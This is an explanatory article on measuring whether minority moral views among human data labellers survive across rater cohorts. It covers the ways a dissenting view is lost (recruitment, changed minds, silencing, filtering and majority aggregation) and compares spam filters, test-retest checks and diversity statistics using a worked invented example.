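# Measuring whether minority moral views survive across successive groups of raters

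## What is being measured, and where a minority view can drop out

Data labelling means attaching answers to text, images or other material so that developers can train and test AI systems on them. Many of the questions labellers answer are factual, such as whether a photograph shows a bird, but some are moral, such as whether an action in a short story was wrong, whether an excuse was reasonable, or which of two acts was worse. Developers then train a model to predict the answers, or score it on how often it matches them. People disagree about the moral questions, and the disagreement may shrink from one group of labellers to the next for several unrelated reasons, only some of which involve anybody changing their mind.

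A *rater* is a person who assigns labels, for pay or as a volunteer; many papers use the term "annotator". An *item* is the thing being judged, and a *cohort* is the group of raters who label in one period or collection round. The *label distribution* of an item is the share of raters who chose each possible answer. *Majority aggregation* replaces the raters' answers with the most common one.

### How moral labels come about

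Most projects write or gather items, show each one to several raters and reduce the answers to a single label. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, built the ETHICS dataset of more than 130,000 examples this way. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote most of the scenarios. Other workers relabelled them, and the researchers threw out scenarios with low agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and they did not save the raw data, so no one can later count how many raters dissented. These choices suited their purpose, which was to test whether models know widely shared norms, and the researchers warn against using the dataset where people significantly disagree.

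Items tend to have few raters. *Scruples* (2020) had five raters compare each pair of actions, and *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), a multilingual collection of moral scenarios, had three per scenario. In the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, 23 trained raters marked the moral values in 35,108 tweets, and most tweets have three or four sets of labels, according to Ren, Mitchell and Roughan's *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026). If one person in eight holds a view, about two-thirds of randomly drawn trios will contain nobody who holds it.

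Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected new answers to 500 ETHICS items, three per item from a pool of five raters. They describe the majority label as "a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". Raters agreed on the final label about 88% of the time, but when they marked which moral principles made an act wrong, their selections overlapped by an average of only 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two raters can therefore give the same verdict from different moral positions, and counting verdicts will miss that difference.

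Models are usually trained to treat the majority label as the only correct answer. A *soft label* instead records the share of raters who chose each answer, so a model learns, for example, that an eighth of them disagreed with the majority. The same choice arises with preference data, where people pick the better of two chatbot replies and developers tune a model towards the chosen replies. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) points out that the major public preference datasets have either one rater per example or one consensus label. It cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and plain error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

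### Noise or information

The older practice is to assume one right label per item and treat raters as imperfect instruments for finding it. Disagreement then counts as noise, which taking the majority cancels. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, accepts this assumption for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird, but objects to extending it to questions with more than one plausible answer, such as whether a comment is toxic. She reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention, and calls plausible differences "human label variation." Some methods try to resolve this variation by aggregating answers or dropping the items on which raters disagree. Others keep it by training on separate answers or soft labels.

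Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, review "perspectivist" work, which treats disagreement as information. They trace part of the older view to a confusion between two senses of "bias". A rater whose answers lie far from the group's average is biased in the statistical sense, but is not necessarily prejudiced or careless. A rater from an affected community may know more about the case than the others.

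The noise view is also hard to apply to contested moral questions, because calling an answer an error requires an answer key, and no key exists that all sides accept. The majority answer cannot serve as the key, because every dissenting answer would then be an error by definition, and the "error rate" would simply be the minority's share.

Some odd answers come from misread questions or random clicks rather than conviction, and the perspectivist review itself treats quality control as an unsolved problem. Ren and her co-authors offer some evidence that the differences between raters are systematic. They added a layer to a language model that learns how each rater departs from the rest, and the average F1 score for predicting individual answers (a measure of accuracy that allows for rare labels) rose from 62.6 to 72.8. The layer could not learn anything useful from random slips, but it could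 learn that a rater consistently misreads the instructions or uses one label freely. The result is therefore evidence against randomness, but it doesn't establish that the differences are moral.

Xu and her co-authors go further and argue for preserving the variation as an end in itself, whether or not it improves a model. Measuring a change in dissent does not require settling whether they are right. Even a developer who regards dissent as noise needs to know whether it fell because raters worked more carefully or because different people did the rating.

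### Held, expressed and recorded views

What a rater believes, what the rater answers and what the finished dataset keeps are three separate things: the *held*, the *expressed* and the *recorded* view. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the first two a statistical form, borrowed from survey research and psychological testing. They model the label that rater *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as

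$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

Here μ is the reading of the item that the population shares, and δ is this rater's stable departure from it. Their sum is the held view. The other terms affect how reliably the rater expresses that view. β is the ambiguity of the item, ρ covers the rater's general tendencies, such as strictness, and σ covers passing disturbances, such as fatigue. The equation does not include the recorded view, which depends on what the project does with the answers afterwards. *Silencing* is a fall in expressed or recorded dissent without a matching fall in held dissent.

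A single answer cannot separate these terms. Chew and colleagues used a dataset on sentence meaning whose raters returned after two months to judge their own earlier answers. Moral datasets rarely include a second round.

### Five ways to lose a dissenter

In an invented example, a project asks two cohorts of 1,000 raters each whether it is wrong to lie to a dying relative to comfort them. Each rater answers once. In the first cohort, 125 raters (12.5%) say "wrong". In the second, 73 (7.3%) do.

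The question is an *anchor item* because its wording is identical both times. Anchor items matter because raters often can't be compared directly, even within one dataset. In the Twitter corpus, Ren and colleagues found groups of raters who had labelled none of the same tweets. The answer "wrong" is a *minority position*, meaning a moral answer, or a consistent pattern of answers, that falls below a share fixed in advance on the first cohort. The *minority share* is the percentage of a cohort that gives it. Suppose one person, invented like the numbers, believes that such a lie wrongs the dying however much it soothes them.

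A person with a minority view may never enter the pool of raters. Fleisig and colleagues note in their 2024 review that American workers on Mechanical Turk are younger and more often white than the country as a whole. A project that changes platform or country also changes its mix of raters. Outsiders can rarely check that mix, since developers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds after 2022, according to an analysis cited by Xu and colleagues. Relabelling by a second population is only a limited check. Hendrycks and colleagues had ten raters in India relabel each short everyday-morality item in their test set, and the majority answer matched the original label 93.9% of the time. That figure compares one majority with another, so it doesn't show how many people dissented in either group.

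She may also have changed her mind, perhaps after a death in the family or after AI exposure, meaning contact with AI output that could affect her answer. In that case, the view is missing from the data because she no longer holds it.

A rater may still hold the minority view that an act is wrong but answer "not wrong". Instructions alone can cause this. The raters for *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023) judged deliberately ambiguous scenarios and could select "Unsure", but they were instructed to "choose definitive answers as much as possible". In one ETHICS task, workers ranked scenarios by pleasantness from the point of view of a typical person from the United States. A rater with unusual views who follows such an instruction will report someone else's views. The stated purpose of a task also matters. The 2024 review describes an experiment in which raters were less willing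 to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code forbids. A rater also has a reason to guess at the majority answer if she suspects that disagreeing will lose her future work.

If she does answer "wrong", a quality filter may remove her. MACE, a common filter, estimates each rater's competence by assuming that anyone who is not spamming gives the correct label, so it doesn't allow for sincere disagreement. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested MACE and two other filters on two datasets that still contained known spammers (19 of 123 raters in one, 40 of 207 in the other). The filters often removed dissenters instead of spammers, and the variety of answers generally fell as they removed more people. Once removals passed about 5% of raters, every filter pushed the average answer away from that of the genuine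 raters. The spammers who did stand out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. On the invented question, a spammer who always clicked "not wrong" would look like an excellent rater.

*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a better filter, which separates systematic disagreement from spam and recovered most of the true labels in simulations. It was less accurate for the minority, partly because some items had too few minority raters, and its accuracy for the minority fell further as spam increased.

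A minority view can drop out last at aggregation, when the majority label replaces a rater's stored answer. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared individual raters with the majority label on eight tasks. When labelling text for disgust, 27 of 82 raters had very low agreement with the majority (below 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Some of them may have been careless, but carelessness is a less obvious explanation for differences between groups. On a sentiment task, Black raters agreed with the majority label less than white raters did, averaging 0.37 against 0.42. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, warn that projects often remove "unreliable" raters before aggregating, so a valid minority opinion can be lost at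 either step.

Each loss leaves its own trace, and a test that detects one can be blind to the next.

| Where the view drops out | Trace | What a test has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Not recruited | The mix of raters differs; people of the same kind answer as before | Minority shares in the two cohorts for the same mix of raters |
| No longer held | Similar people give different answers, in private as well | Answers from the same or similar raters over time |
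| Held but not expressed | Dissent returns when raters can answer safely or under other instructions | Ordinary answers and protected answers |
| Expressed but screened out | Dissenters are in the raw file and missing from the filtered one | Minority share before and after the filter |
| Recorded but outvoted | Individual answers contain the dissent; final labels do not | Individual answers and aggregated labels |

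Survey researchers have a similar list in the total survey error framework. As *Big data, big problems* (2021) describes it, the framework separates errors of representation (who answers) from errors of measurement, which include mistakes in processing the answers. Four of the five losses fit this framework. The exception is the loss of a view that people no longer hold, because a dataset with fewer dissenters is then accurate.

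Other people can make only those comparisons that a project's published data allow. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail: the aggregated label alone, the label distribution, each rater's anonymous answers, and those answers together with information about the raters. In the invented example, both cohorts would get the same aggregated label, so the fall would be visible in the label distributions but not in the aggregated labels. Checking whether recruitment caused the fall requires the fourth level, and even that level doesn't include beliefs that raters kept to themselves.

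The second cohort has 52 fewer dissenters than the first, 73 compared with 125. These are counts of individual answers, so outvoting cannot have produced the difference. Any of the other four losses could have, including filtering if the project screened its raters before counting them. Chance differences in who was sampled could also have produced it. Several of these causes may have worked at once, even in opposite directions. For example, if the second cohort included more people who object to comforting lies, that could hide a good deal of silencing. The fall alone therefore doesn't show which causes were at work.

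## Deciding what counts as a minority position and what is only error

A project can define a minority position as a rare answer to one item, or as a consistent pattern in the same raters' answers across several items. The single-item definition needs only the label distribution, so anyone can apply it to published data. But it counts accidental answers as well as sincere ones, and nearly every rater makes mistakes sometimes. If raters pressed the wrong button on 5% of items, 64% of them would give at least one unintended answer in a batch of 20.

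Differing from the majority is also too common to define a minority position by itself. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that raters in four content-moderation datasets departed from the majority label often, from an average of 26% of the time for violence to 47% for offensiveness. The raters used four- or five-point scales, so some departures may be only one point. Researchers therefore have to specify how rare an answer must be to count as a minority position. If the threshold in the invented example is 20% of the first cohort, the 12.5% who said it is wrong to lie to a dying relative fall below it.

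### Why a pattern needs rater identities and shared items

Suppose the first cohort also answered a second anchor item, whether it is wrong to tell a widow falsely that her husband died without pain, and 125 of the 1,000 raters said "wrong", as many as dissented on the first item. The label distributions would be the same whether 125 people gave both dissenting answers or 250 people gave one each. If the two answers were unrelated, about 16 people would give both by chance (12.5% of 125). An overlap of 90 would point to a shared position. A researcher can measure the overlap only if the same raters answered both items and the data file links each answer to a rater's code.

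Large moral datasets often fail the second condition. In the Twitter corpus that Ren and colleagues studied, each rater labelled only about a seventh of the tweets on average, so some pairs of raters have no tweets in common. If two raters read different tweets and one marks more of them as disloyal, nobody can tell whether that rater is quicker to see disloyalty or had more of it to read. Ren and colleagues say these gaps stopped them from estimating raters' tendencies and items' difficulty across the whole corpus.

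Raters who had seen similar tweets could still be compared. Two such raters both leaned towards marking harm and away from marking care, but one tended to find fairness content and the other tended to find none. Raters who are similar in one moral domain can therefore differ in another, so a project should define its rating patterns within each domain.

A consistent pattern may also be a habit, such as strictness in a rater who calls everything wrong. Calling only comforting lies wrong, by contrast, shows a view about lying. When Ren and colleagues replaced what the simpler version of their model had learned about each rater with a count of how often that rater used each label, the model predicted about as well. They argue that the learned values still contain something more, because the two sets of numbers differ in size. But part of the pattern is clearly how freely a person uses a label.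 The equation from Chew and colleagues separates such general tendencies (ρ) from a rater's stable departure on a particular item (δ).

### What else makes moral labels vary

The text itself causes some disagreement. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, used entropy (defined in the next section) to measure how spread out each item's labels were, then tried to predict that spread from properties of the text. Those properties explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement for a set of arguments labelled for human values, 10% for Reddit posts labelled for moral foundations, and 18% for tweets. Complexity contributed most in all three datasets. In the posts and tweets, irony was associated with more disagreement and storytelling with less.

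Anchor items should therefore be short and plain, since some of the "dissent" on a convoluted item is confusion. Falk and Lapesa had no information about the raters, so the unexplained 82% to 97% mixes moral views with habits, slips and unmeasured properties of the text.

The moral value being labelled also matters. When Ren and colleagues modelled raters individually, predictions of moral labels improved by nearly 20 points for authority and purity, but by about 10 for care and 7 for fairness. They connect this with psychological research in which people across the political spectrum endorse care and fairness, while fewer endorse the other values.

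### Asking the same rater again

The most direct test for carelessness is to ask the same person the same question again later. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone can save five lives by causing one death. They asked again six to eight days later, with the characters renamed to make the stories less familiar. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the answers changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint from "should do it" to "should not" or the reverse, with a range of 8% to 20% across the dilemmas. The average reversal covered more than half the scale, so few of the reversals can have been small shifts around the midpoint.

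Some people may have changed their minds for good reasons, and such changes ought to last, so the researchers ran a third round with 241 of the participants. People who had reversed a judgment once were more likely to do so again, with odds about five times as high. Only about 19% of the reversals came from participants who said that reflection or discussion had changed their mind. People remember their own reasoning poorly, so this second finding is weak by itself, but it is consistent with the first.

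Medical choices show similar instability. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, had 404 people choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. Participants changed their answers to these six between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. Some participants also came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or their views may have been settling, and the researchers concede that they cannot tell which from the choices alone.

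Some disagreement still reflects lasting differences between people. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six raters scored some of the same photographs again after five months. Their new scores correlated at 0.79 with their old ones, while different raters' scores correlated at only 0.63 to 0.68. Photographs are not moral questions, but the gap shows that lasting personal differences can be detected despite considerable noise.

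Slips distort small minorities most, because so many more people are available to slip into the minority answer than out of it. Suppose that 8% of the invented first cohort would give the opposite answer if asked again, which is the lowest reversal rate for any dilemma between the first two rounds of the dilemma study. Suppose also that nobody's view has changed and that slips are equally likely in both directions. A person's two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so the slip rate *e* satisfies

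$$2e(1-e) = 0.08, \qquad e \approx 0.042$$

If a share *p* of the cohort really holds the minority view, the share who answer "wrong" is

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = 0.125, \qquad p \approx 0.091$$

On these assumptions, the 125 "wrong" answers would come from about 87 people who hold the view and 38 who don't. (Elsewhere, the example keeps to the simpler assumption that all 125 meant what they answered.)

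The project has to ask everybody again, including the majority. If 8% of raters reverse their answers, 80 people switch, 40 in each direction, and the number of dissenters stays at 125. If the project re-asked only the original 125 dissenters, it would find 85 still dissenting and might conclude that a third of them had been persuaded.

Asking raters to label the same item again does not expose a mistake they repeat. Chew and colleagues illustrate this with a rater who lacks medical knowledge and twice labels a true claim about vitamin D and fractures as false. A rater who misreads the instructions in the same way each time will look as consistent as one with a conviction.

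### Related questions and reasons

Asking a related question can catch slips without waiting a week. If the slip rate is the same and the 91 people who object to comforting lies also object in the widow's case, about 84 of them would answer "wrong" to both questions. Of the 909 who don't object, only about two would slip on both. Requiring both answers removes almost all the false dissenters and loses about seven real ones. This is the main practical argument for defining a position as a pattern of answers.

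The loss grows if the questions are less closely related than the project supposed. For example, someone may think that we owe the truth to the dying but not to the bereaved. A second question also doesn't identify a rater who clicks "wrong" every time. To do that, the project needs an item on which the same conviction leads to "not wrong", such as whether it is wrong to refuse a dying relative a comforting lie.

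Researchers can also ask raters to explain their labels. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), the dataset on sentence meaning that Chew and colleagues analysed, raters gave a reason for each label and later judged whether their own and other raters' reasons held up. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after raters reviewed their own labels, and to 0.69 after peers reviewed them. A label that its own rater rejects is very probably a mistake. Peer review is riskier for moral questions, because peers may reject a reason only because they don't share the view behind it. Agreement would then rise because dissenting labels had been removed. Having raters highlight the words that decided them, as in the hate-speech dataset HateXplain, takes less work.

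Giving reasons for an answer can change it, though. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a qualitative study of kidney allocation, four participants changed their minds while reasoning about whether a fact such as a patient's dependents mattered. A project should therefore collect and keep the answers to all its anchor items before it asks anyone to explain them.

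### Separating spam from group disagreement

Many datasets contain neither repeat answers nor reasons. A statistical model can still look for structure in who disagreed with whom. *NUTMEG* sorts answers into spam and group disagreement as follows:

1. Every rater belongs to a known group, such as an age band, and every group has one true label for each item.
2. Every rater has a competence, which is the probability of answering a given item in earnest.
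3. A rater who answers in earnest gives the group's label. Otherwise the answer comes from a personal habit, such as favouring the first button.
4. The program searches for the group labels, competences and habits that together make the recorded answers most probable.

For rater *j* from group *k*, the probability of giving answer *a* to item *i* is

$$P(A_{ij}=a) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a=T_{ik}] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

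where θ is the rater's competence, T is the group's true label, ξ is the rater's habit when not trying, and the bold 1 equals one if the answer matches the group's label and zero if it doesn't.

If older raters tended to answer "wrong" to the invented question and younger raters "not wrong", the MACE filter would treat one side as wrong and mark it down. NUTMEG can give each age group its own label, so older raters aren't marked down for agreeing with each other. In simulations, NUTMEG's estimates of rater competence correlated at 0.81 with true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

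The researchers also tested how large a minority has to be for its labels to be recovered. They simulated 150 raters in two groups and 500 items with two possible answers. The groups disagreed on 20% of the items, and the average rater spammed 10% of the time. The researchers varied the minority's share of the raters from 10% to 50% and the number of labels per item from 3 to 15. Five raters per item were enough to recover 92% of the minority's true labels when the minority made up 30% of the raters, but more than 15 were needed for the same accuracy when it made up 10%.

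The 92% figure overstates how well the method recovers minority views. Because the groups agreed on 80% of the items, copying the majority's true label would score 80% for the minority. If NUTMEG got all the agreed items right, then 92% means it recovered the minority's label on about 60% of the contested items, which are the ones that matter here. The task is difficult because there are so few raters. When the minority is 10% of the pool, five randomly chosen raters include none of its members 59% of the time.

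NUTMEG overestimated disagreement when there was very little of it, so it could hide the last stage of a minority view's disappearance. It also assumes that everyone in a group shares one view, so the woman in the first section, who thinks that a comforting lie wrongs the dying, would look like a spammer if most people of her age and background disagreed. The researchers suggest grouping raters by their answers instead of their demographics, but they did not test this.

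### Polarization that groups do and do not explain

Another approach measures how sharply opinion on an item is split and then works out whether the split follows group lines. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, use a measure of polarization that looks for a second peak in the answers. Starting from the most popular point on the scale and moving outwards, the shares should keep falling. The measure takes the largest rise instead and divides it by the height of the main peak:

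$$\text{nDFU} = \frac{\max_{i \neq m}\,(f_i - f_{i'})}{f_m}$$

Here *f* is the share of raters at a point, *m* is the most popular point, and *i′* is the point one step closer to *m* than *i*. If the shares on a five-point scale are 50%, 10%, 0%, 10% and 30%, the largest rise is 20 percentage points, from the fourth point to the fifth, and polarization is 20/50, or 0.4. A yes/no item always scores zero, because a dip between peaks requires at least three possible answers. This method would work on the invented question only if its answers were graded.

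To attribute polarization to a group, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos first calculate the polarization among that group's members on each item and average it over the items. They then shuffle each item's raters into random groups of the same sizes and calculate the average again, many times over. If women are less divided among themselves than random groups of equal size, gender explains part of the split. The score is

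$$\text{apunim} = \frac{P_{\text{group}} - P_{\text{random}}}{1 - P_{\text{random}}}$$

and a significance test checks whether it differs from what shuffling alone would produce. The calculation goes item by item because opposite splits can cancel. If men find one comment toxic and women find another toxic, pooling the two comments makes both groups look internally divided.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found significant scores for race in three of their four datasets on toxic or unsafe text, and for gender in at least two. By the printed formula, a positive score means that a group is more divided internally than chance would predict, but they interpret it as disagreement between the group and everyone else. Their results are evidence that group membership matters, but readers cannot safely use the signs of the scores to identify which groups disagree with the rest.

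Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also report polarization that no grouping of raters can explain. For each item, they searched the possible groups of three or more raters for the one with the least internal polarization, and treated the polarization that remained as unattributable. In the two datasets with five or six raters per item, this remainder was often above zero and sometimes reached the maximum of 1. In the two with about 70 or more raters per item, it was always zero. They suggest that small samples may lack members of the group that would explain the split.

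Simple counting explains much of this contrast. Three raters who give the same answer have zero polarization, and any eleven raters on a five-point scale must include three who gave the same answer. With 70 raters, the remainder therefore had to be zero, whether or not the three had anything else in common. An unattributable remainder is mainly a sign that an item has too few raters, not evidence that the dissent is noise. Nor does a remainder of zero show that the dissent comes from a real social group.

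Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that their estimates gained little reliability beyond 20 raters per item, but 20 is too few for a small minority. Twenty raters would include two or three people from a group that makes up 12.5% of the pool, and the measure needs at least three. Recruiting more people from that group is cheaper than adding raters at random, and *NUTMEG* also recommends it.

### Fixing the choices before the second cohort answers

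Researchers using these methods must still decide which answers count as the position, how rare those answers must be, how many related items a rater must answer consistently, and which items to use. If they decide after seeing the second cohort's answers, they can find a decline in almost any data. A test at the usual 5% level will flag about two of 40 items as changed even when opinion hasn't moved on any of them, and the researchers can then present whichever one shows a decline as the minority position of interest.

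The project should also use the threshold only once, to list the minority positions in the first cohort, and then follow those positions however common they become. If it recalculated for each cohort which positions were below 20%, a position that grew from 12.5% to 22% would drop off the list while one that shrank would stay on, so the list would exaggerate the decline of minority views.

Choosing items in advance is not enough if the choice depends on the same answers that supply the starting figure. Suppose that true dissent is 12.5% on every one of 1,000 items, that five raters label each item, and that nobody slips. A project wants contested questions, so it keeps the items on which at least one rater dissented. The chance that an item passes is

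$$1 - 0.875^5 \approx 0.487$$

so about 487 items survive. They contain all 625 dissenting answers, out of 2,435 answers in total, which is 25.7%. The project then puts the surviving items to five new raters each, from the same population. Now 12.5% dissent. Dissent appears to have halved, although nobody changed their mind.

This is regression to the mean. The project selected items that had, by luck, drawn more than their share of dissenters, and the luck did not repeat. Going back to the same five raters would have given 25.7% again, so the error arises when a new cohort replaces the old one. More raters per item make it smaller:

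| Raters per item | Dissent on the selected items at first | Dissent among new raters | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37.9% | 12.5% | 25.4 points |
| 5 | 25.7% | 12.5% | 13.2 points |
| 10 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 4.5 points |
| 20 | 13.4% | 12.5% | 0.9 points |

Selecting items for agreement, as ETHICS does, has the opposite effect. If a project kept only the items on which five raters were unanimous, dissent would seem to rise from zero to 12.5% when new raters answered them.

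A project can avoid this problem by choosing items by subject, or by choosing them on one set of answers and measuring the starting level of dissent on another. Keswani and colleagues took the second approach when they picked their repeated kidney comparisons from a separate pilot study. A project with only one cohort can split it at random, select items using one half's answers, and measure dissent in the other half. If the project in the invented example chose the question about the dying relative for its subject, before anyone had answered it, regression to the mean from item selection cannot explain the fall from 12.5% to 7.3%.

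## Choosing statistics: entropy, tail mass and the number of raters

In the invented example, one share per cohort is enough to describe the change, from 12.5% to 7.3%. A project with hundreds of items, some with three or more possible answers, has hundreds of such shares to summarize. The usual summary statistics, which come from ecology and information theory, measure how varied a set of answers is, but a set can stay varied even as one view disappears from it.

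### Following named positions

The simplest statistic is the minority share. For position *k* in cohort *t*, it is the number of raters who gave that answer divided by the number who answered:

$$p_{k,t} = \frac{n_{k,t}}{n_t}$$

The share of raters who take a given position on an item is correct on average, however few raters label each item. If the true dissent rate is 12.5% on every item and five raters label each of many items, about 12.5% of all the answers will be dissenting. But each share covers only one position on one item, so a large project has too many shares to read one by one.

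Tail mass adds up the shares of all the positions that were minority positions in the first cohort. If *M* is the list of those positions,

$$T_t = \sum_{k \in M} p_{k,t}$$

Tail mass is useful when an item has several rare answers, but it can fail to show the loss of one position if another grows. Because the list stays fixed, for the reasons given in the previous section, tail mass also leaves out any position that first appears in the second cohort. A project should count those new positions separately.

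Both statistics depend on a list of minority positions that the project must draw up from the first cohort, which is impossible when the groups are too small. If five raters judge an item, a single dissenter accounts for 20% of the answers, so no answer given could count as a minority position under a threshold of "below 20%".

### Measuring spread

Shannon entropy is the best-known measure of how spread out a label distribution is:

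$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about the next rater's answer. It is zero when all raters agree and highest when every answer is equally common. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms, which are used here, and the bit with base-2 logarithms. The invented question had an entropy of 0.377 nats in the first cohort and 0.261 nats in the second. The first figure equals 0.544 bits, so a project that used different units for its two cohorts could report a large change where there was none.

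Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, warns ecologists against reading entropy as an amount of diversity. A forest with 16 equally common species is twice as diverse, on any ordinary understanding, as one with eight, but their entropies are 4 bits and 3 bits. He recommends converting entropy to an effective number, which is the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy. For labels, it is the effective number of positions:

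$$D = e^{H}$$

For the invented question, the effective number of positions falls from 1.46 to 1.30. Splitting every position into two equal halves doubles this number but only adds a constant to the entropy.

The Gini-Simpson index is easier to explain to somebody outside the field. It is the chance that two randomly chosen raters give different answers:

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

Diversity of views can be measured by the probability that two randomly chosen raters disagree, a statistic that *Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions* (2024) credits to a 1949 paper by Simpson. In the invented example, this probability falls from 0.219 in the first cohort to 0.135 in the second.

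The same change can look large or small depending on the statistic. Between the two cohorts, the minority share fell by 42%, the Gini-Simpson index by 38%, entropy by 31% and the effective number by 11%. A report could therefore describe the same answers as an 11% fall in diversity or a 42% fall in dissent.

Measures of spread also don't show which answer is most common. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that an item which 20% of raters label positive has the same variance as one which 80% label positive, although the majorities are opposite. Entropy and the Gini-Simpson index have the same symmetry. If 87.5% of the second cohort had said "wrong", the minority view would have become the majority view without changing either measure.

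An "unsure" option causes another difficulty, because if every rater chose it, the Gini-Simpson index would be zero, as though all had agreed on a moral view. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, propose a variant for tasks in which raters can say that an item has no solution. It is the probability that one rater says there is no solution or, if that rater does answer, that a second rater who also answers gives a different answer. When every rater is unsure, this variant equals one. That suits their purpose of finding ambiguous items, but it doesn't distinguish undecided raters from raters who disagree. A project that tracks minority views should report the share of "unsure" answers separately.

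### Rising diversity and a vanished position

Suppose the invented project has another anchor item, on whether a nurse should tell a frightened patient that an operation has no risk when it has a small one. Raters can answer "allowed", "required" or "wrong". In the first cohort, 80% say "allowed", 10% say "required" and 10% say "wrong". In the second, 55% say "allowed", 45% say "required" and nobody says "wrong".

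| Statistic | Lie to a dying relative, first → second cohort | Nurse's reassurance, first → second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy (nats) | 0.377 → 0.261 | 0.639 → 0.688 |
| Effective number of positions | 1.46 → 1.30 | 1.89 → 1.99 |
| Gini-Simpson index | 0.219 → 0.135 | 0.340 → 0.495 |
| Tail mass | 12.5% → 7.3% | 20% → 45% |
| Minority share of "wrong" | 12.5% → 7.3% | 10% → 0% |

On the nurse item, the people who thought the reassurance wrong have disappeared from the data, but only the last row shows it. Entropy, the effective number, the Gini-Simpson index and tail mass all rise, because opinion is more evenly divided than before and the positions that used to be rare have more combined support. A project that tracked only these four statistics would conclude that moral diversity had grown.

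A different measure of diversity would have given the opposite verdict. Entropy and the Gini-Simpson index can each be converted into a member of a family of effective numbers called Hill numbers, after the ecologist Mark Hill:

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_k p_k^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

At *q* = 0 the formula counts the positions that at least one rater gave. As *q* approaches 1 it becomes the effective number above, and at *q* = 2 it is one divided by the chance that two raters agree. Rare positions count for less as *q* increases (Leinster, *Entropy and Diversity*, 2020). On the nurse item, diversity falls from 3 to 2 at *q* = 0 and from 2.33 to 1.99 at *q* = 0.5, but rises from 1.89 to 1.99 at *q* = 1 and from 1.52 to 1.98 at *q* = 2. Someone who chose *q* after seeing the results could therefore report either a rise or a fall.

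Slips make the number of positions in a cohort an unreliable measure. At the slip rate of about 4% estimated in the previous section, a cohort of 1,000 would produce about 40 stray answers. If half of them landed on "wrong", that position would appear about 20 times even if nobody held it. The number of positions also grows with the number of raters, since a larger cohort is more likely to include somebody with an unusual view.

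Each named position needs its own line in the results, showing its share in every cohort. Entropy or the Gini-Simpson index can go beside those lines to describe how divided opinion is overall. If there are too many positions to print, the project can print the minority positions it listed in advance and publish the rest as data.

Entropy also depends on how a project divides answers into positions. If it split "wrong" into "somewhat wrong" and "very wrong", and the 12.5% divided equally between them, entropy would rise from 0.377 to 0.463 although nobody's view had changed. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) lists this as a shortcoming of Hill numbers, which assume that all types are completely dissimilar. Alternatives such as Rao's quadratic entropy weight each pair of answers by how far apart they are, so splitting one view into two near-identical ones adds little. But somebody then has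 to decide how far "required" is from "allowed", which is itself a moral judgement. Keeping the answer options identical for every cohort avoids the problem for most items.

### Averaging over items or pooling the labels

For a dataset with many items, one can either calculate the entropy of each item's labels and average the results, or pool all the labels and calculate a single entropy. Jost shows that the average can never exceed the pooled entropy, because the pooled entropy also includes the differences between items.

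Suppose 10% of raters call one act wrong and 90% call another act wrong. Each item has an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the average is also 0.325. The pooled labels are half "wrong" and half "not wrong", with an entropy of 0.693. If every dissenter on both items then joined the majority, the average would fall to zero, but the pooled entropy would still be 0.693 because half the labels would still be "wrong". The average per item is therefore the right choice for tracking dissent, and pooled entropy is close to useless. However, the average can miss a loss of dissent on one item if dissent grows on another.

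Agreement scores such as Fleiss's kappa can also fail to show that a minority view is shrinking. They compare the disagreement on each item with the disagreement expected by chance from the pooled labels. If 12.5% of raters said "wrong" on every item in a set, the disagreement on each item would equal the pooled disagreement, and kappa would be about zero. It would still be about zero if the share fell to 7.3% on every item. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos review earlier criticisms of these scores, including their sensitivity to skewed data, which a small minority produces.

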